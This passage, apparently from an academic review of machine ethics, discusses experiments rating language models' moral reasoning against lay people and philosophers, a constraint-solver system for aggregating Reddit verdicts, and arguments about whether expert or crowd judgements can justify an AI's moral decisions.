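In the first experiment, 590 raters judged answers to 12 published dilemmas. No model did significantly worse than lay people on any skill, and several did better. GPT-4o's answers scored 0.33 above the lay answers for spotting relevant features, so a rater would prefer GPT-4o's answer 58% of the time.

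Published dilemmas usually mention only the relevant features, and the models may have seen them in training. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new dilemmas that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, and recruited 586 raters. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than lay people at spotting those features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.35 below lay people, so raters would prefer its answer to a lay person's only 41% of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the finding that tidy dilemmas make the task easier will probably stay relevant longer than the scores.

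The second experiment also included answers by professional moral philosophers, which did no better than the lay answers on any of the five skills. However, the raters were not experts, so the result measures which answers convinced the public, and a careful answer may not be the most convincing one. The researchers also used only the best of the four to six lay answers to each dilemma and the best of three by philosophers, so the comparison does not show how typical members of each group differ. Still, the result does not support choosing ethicists as judges on the grounds that they reason better.

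### Combining reasons by constraint solving

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, built a system that combines reasons and derives a verdict from them. The judges are lay users of the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model, GPT-5.1, reads each comment and records whether it implies that the poster caused harm, did so intentionally, showed empathy and apologised. It also rates the comment from 1 to 5 on five measures of quality. On questions of harm and intention, the comment's weight is

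weight = (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias

For questions about empathy and apology, the ratings for ethical principle and fairness replace those for justification and deliberation. Weights range from 2 to 50, so one excellent comment can outweigh 24 of the worst.

A program called a constraint solver then looks for the set of answers that contradicts the least total weight of comments. A fixed table turns these answers into a verdict. The poster is not at fault if there was no harm, and is at fault if the harm was intentional. If the harm was unintentional, nobody is at fault when the poster showed empathy or apologised, and otherwise everyone is.

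Munir and colleagues present the solver as a way to make the result logically consistent. However, they gave it no rules linking the four questions, so it only takes a weighted majority vote on each question separately. The table does the rest. Voting on reasons in this way can overturn a majority verdict even when all comments have the same weight:

| | Was there harm? | Was it intentional? | Verdict from the table |
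|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | Yes | Yes | At fault |
| Comment 2 | Yes | No, and the poster showed empathy | Not at fault |
| Comment 3 | No | Yes | Not at fault |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | At fault |

Two of the three commenters think the poster did nothing wrong, but combining the commenters' reasons leads to the opposite verdict. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A majority vote on the verdict follows the judges' conclusions, while combining their reasons follows their premises, and neither procedure is obviously better.

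On 600 posts, the system disagreed with the popular verdict 372 times, or 62%. The popular verdict, as on the forum itself, is that of the highest-scoring comment, not that of most commenters. In most of the disagreements, the system found fault with posters whom the top comment had excused. In one of these, a few well-argued comments had pointed out that the person the poster called a creep was autistic. The researchers had selected posts on which commenters were sharply divided, so the rate of disagreement would probably be lower on other posts.

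Human reviewers who saw neither verdict agreed with the system on 86% of 50 posts. If those posts were typical, the reviewers can have agreed with the top comment on at most 52% of them, so their judgements were clearly closer to the system's. However, the reviewers were few and similar in background, and only one reviewed each post. The increase in blame may also come partly from the table, in which no apology excuses intentional harm. The designers chose that moral position, and someone who rejects it has no reason to accept the verdicts it produces.

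### From "is" to "ought"

Even if a model passes every one of these tests and shows beyond doubt that most ethicists would permit an act, the act may still be wrong. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) bases its criticism of machine ethics on a principle often traced to David Hume, that no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a moral conclusion. "Most ethicists would permit this" is a descriptive premise, so the conclusion "this is permissible" requires a further premise connecting what ethicists would permit to what is permissible.

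Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject one obvious justification, that machines ought to reflect the values people hold, because people often hold bad values and whole societies have approved of slavery. If designers filter out the bad values first, then the moral justification comes from the principles they use to filter. They apply this argument to the Bayesian model of Moral Machine visitors. The model involves no mistake as a summary of what people prefer, but the website never varied the race of the characters. Leaving race out was an ethical decision by the designers. It made the data a less accurate record of what people value, and it did not morally justify the remaining preferences.

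Kim, Donaldson and Hooker consider machines that learn from ethicists, such as GenEth. One defence of this approach is that ethicists' intuitions are more likely than other people's to match valid principles. They reply that nobody can check this without identifying the valid principles independently, and anyone who could do that would not need the ethicists.

That last step doesn't follow, because people can be confident about particular cases, such as that torturing a patient for fun is wrong, without knowing a general principle that covers all cases. They could use the clear cases to check ethicists, much as one checks a thermometer in ice and boiling water before using it in between. The earlier doubt remains, since ethicists who judge clear cases accurately may not judge ambiguous ones accurately, but this is a question about evidence rather than a fallacy.

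The objection also doesn't show that models with a latent verdict are invalid, because their likelihood already supplies the missing premise. A modeller who sets a judge's reliability at 0.8 has assumed a connection between what the judge says and what is right. Given that assumption, she can validly use Bayes' rule to derive a moral probability from the verdicts, but neither the rule nor the verdicts can justify the assumption. Models that report only the share of judges who agree don't need such a premise, but without it they yield no moral advice until someone adds a rule such as "follow the majority".

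Kim, Donaldson and Hooker would give observation a smaller role. In their approach, ethical principles come from reasoning about action, and data are used to check whether an act satisfies them. For instance, a principle of respect for autonomy might make a patient's beliefs and wishes relevant, and a model can estimate those. This avoids the gap but does not remove the disagreement, because ethicists who disagree about case C may well also disagree about which principles are valid or what respect for autonomy requires.

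### Verdicts as expert evidence

The missing premise could be that experts' verdicts are evidence of what is right, or that combining people's views is a fair way to decide. Schuster and Kilov argue that these are separate justifications. A person who disagrees with a machine's decision could have a moral-epistemic reason to accept it if it is likely to be correct, just as passengers have reason to trust a pilot. She could also have a political reason if the decision came from a legitimate procedure, just as voters have reason to accept an election they lost. They think either reason would be enough, but that current methods of aligning AI with human values provide neither.

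Condorcet's jury theorem is the basis for the hope that a group can be wiser than its members. Adding independent judges makes the majority more reliable if each judge is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time. With 101 judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

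Schuster and Kilov compare moral judgement with face recognition. A program trained on clear, correctly labelled photographs of Barack Obama can identify him in a blurred photograph that people find hard. But it may fail to recognise Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, even in a clear photograph if the people who labelled its data did not know his face. Its makers can discover this failure by testing it on photographs whose subjects they know. An ambiguous moral case could be like the blurred photograph of Obama, where patterns from easy cases give the right answer, or like the photograph of Rudd, where the judges were never reliable. Nobody has an independent way to tell which. If a society undervalues old people, for example, most of its members might wrongly favour saving the young, and more data from them would only make a program more confident in the same mistake.

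Schuster and Kilov's argument concerns crowds, but they don't think experts solve the problem. Peter Singer has argued that moral philosophers should reach sound conclusions more often than other people because they know the arguments and have time to think. Schuster and Kilov answer that philosophers disagree about particular cases, general principles and the nature of morality itself, so there is no accepted way to identify the real experts in advance. Ethicists face the same problem when they try to identify their moral peers.

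This is a strong argument against deferring to a machine on an ambiguous case, but a weaker one against treating verdicts as *some* evidence. A doctor who finds that all ten ethicists forbid what she was about to do has a good reason to stop and think, even if she can't prove that ethicists are reliable. A 6–4 split is much weaker evidence. In either case she would learn more from the ethicists' reasons, which she can assess for herself without first deciding how far to trust the ethicists.

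### Aggregation as a fair procedure

Many supporters of learning from public judgements see it as a way for a community to decide together, and don't claim that it finds moral truth. Schuster and Kilov reply that labelling examples isn't voting. They imagine a public divided over whether past substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. In a referendum, people debate a stated policy, know what they are voting for and can see how their votes affect the result. People who judge transplant cases for a program don't know which policy it will learn from them, have had no chance to debate that policy, and can't find out afterwards how their answers influenced it.

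A public vote on principles does not fully solve this problem. The AI company Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The votes revealed two opinion groups that disagreed on issues including whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Schuster and Kilov accept that a deliberative vote could give people a political reason to accept the principles themselves. But training then turns the principles into behaviour in a way that voters neither understand nor control. A sentencing program trained on democratically chosen principles could learn to recommend long prison terms for minor drug offences, even though no voter could have predicted this.

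Some of these problems apply less to small Bayesian models than to large neural networks. A panel can see a hierarchical model's weights, and can remove any judge to see what changes. It could also discuss the fitted model and vote on whether to adopt it. A more serious problem is that ten ethicists have no mandate from the patients their decisions affect. If the procedure is justified by its fairness to those who must live with the result, patients and the public have a stronger claim than ethicists to be the judges.

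The two replies therefore support choosing different judges and reporting different results. Someone who justifies the panel by its expertise should choose the most reliable judges and estimate a latent verdict. If the justification is fairness, the panel should represent the people affected and the report should show how its members divide, because a fair majority decision does not become more legitimate when a model gives it a 94% probability of being correct. A designer who recruits ethicists for their expertise and then defends the result as democratic has mixed the two justifications, and neither fully supports the result.

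### Moral choices within the procedure

Even after choosing the right judges, a designer has to decide how to combine their views. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that a machine can't avoid moral theory by following collective preferences, though social choice theory might suggest it can. Somebody must still decide who has standing, how to measure their views and which aggregation rule to use. These are moral decisions, and in their view aggregation makes them harder to see.

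Their example is a platform deciding whether to remove a post that contains "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. Even if everyone agrees on how three features count, the rule for combining them still matters:

| Feature | Removing the post | Keeping the post |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a naked child | For | Against |
| In the public domain | Neutral | For |
| Historically important | Against | For |

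If an option is permissible when at least two features favour it, keeping the post is the platform's only permissible option. If a single feature against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. The facts don't determine which rule is right, and neither would asking more people how the features count.

Anyone who builds a Bayesian model of an expert panel has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The modeller makes the first decision by recruiting the judges and the second by designing the questionnaire. If the questionnaire allows only "permissible" or "impermissible", a judge who considers an act a trivial wrong gives the same answer as one who considers it an atrocity. The third decision is the choice between an error model, a vote and a weighted average of theories. The panel could vote on all three decisions, but that vote would also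 need a rule, so someone eventually has to defend a choice with moral reasons.

This counts against claims that aggregation is neutral, but not against using it. A designer who programs in a single ethical theory makes moral choices that are at least as large, and Baum and Slavkovik accept that social aggregation is sometimes helpful. They object most to hiding the choices in learned models or vague procedures. An explicit Bayesian model has the advantage that its priors, likelihoods and losses are written down, so critics can test how much they matter.

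Schuster and Kilov look for a justification that requires neither proven moral expertise nor a direct vote. Most people accept controversial decisions by public health officials because elected institutions oversee the officials, and because the officials can give reasonable grounds that others may contest. Schuster and Kilov suggest holding AI systems to the same two conditions, and add that the reasons a system gives must be the ones that produced its decision. A hospital could meet the first condition by making a publicly accountable body responsible for the panel and the model. Reporting the share of judges who agree would not meet the second, because a patient who learns that 60% of ethicists would permit an act still doesn't know why.
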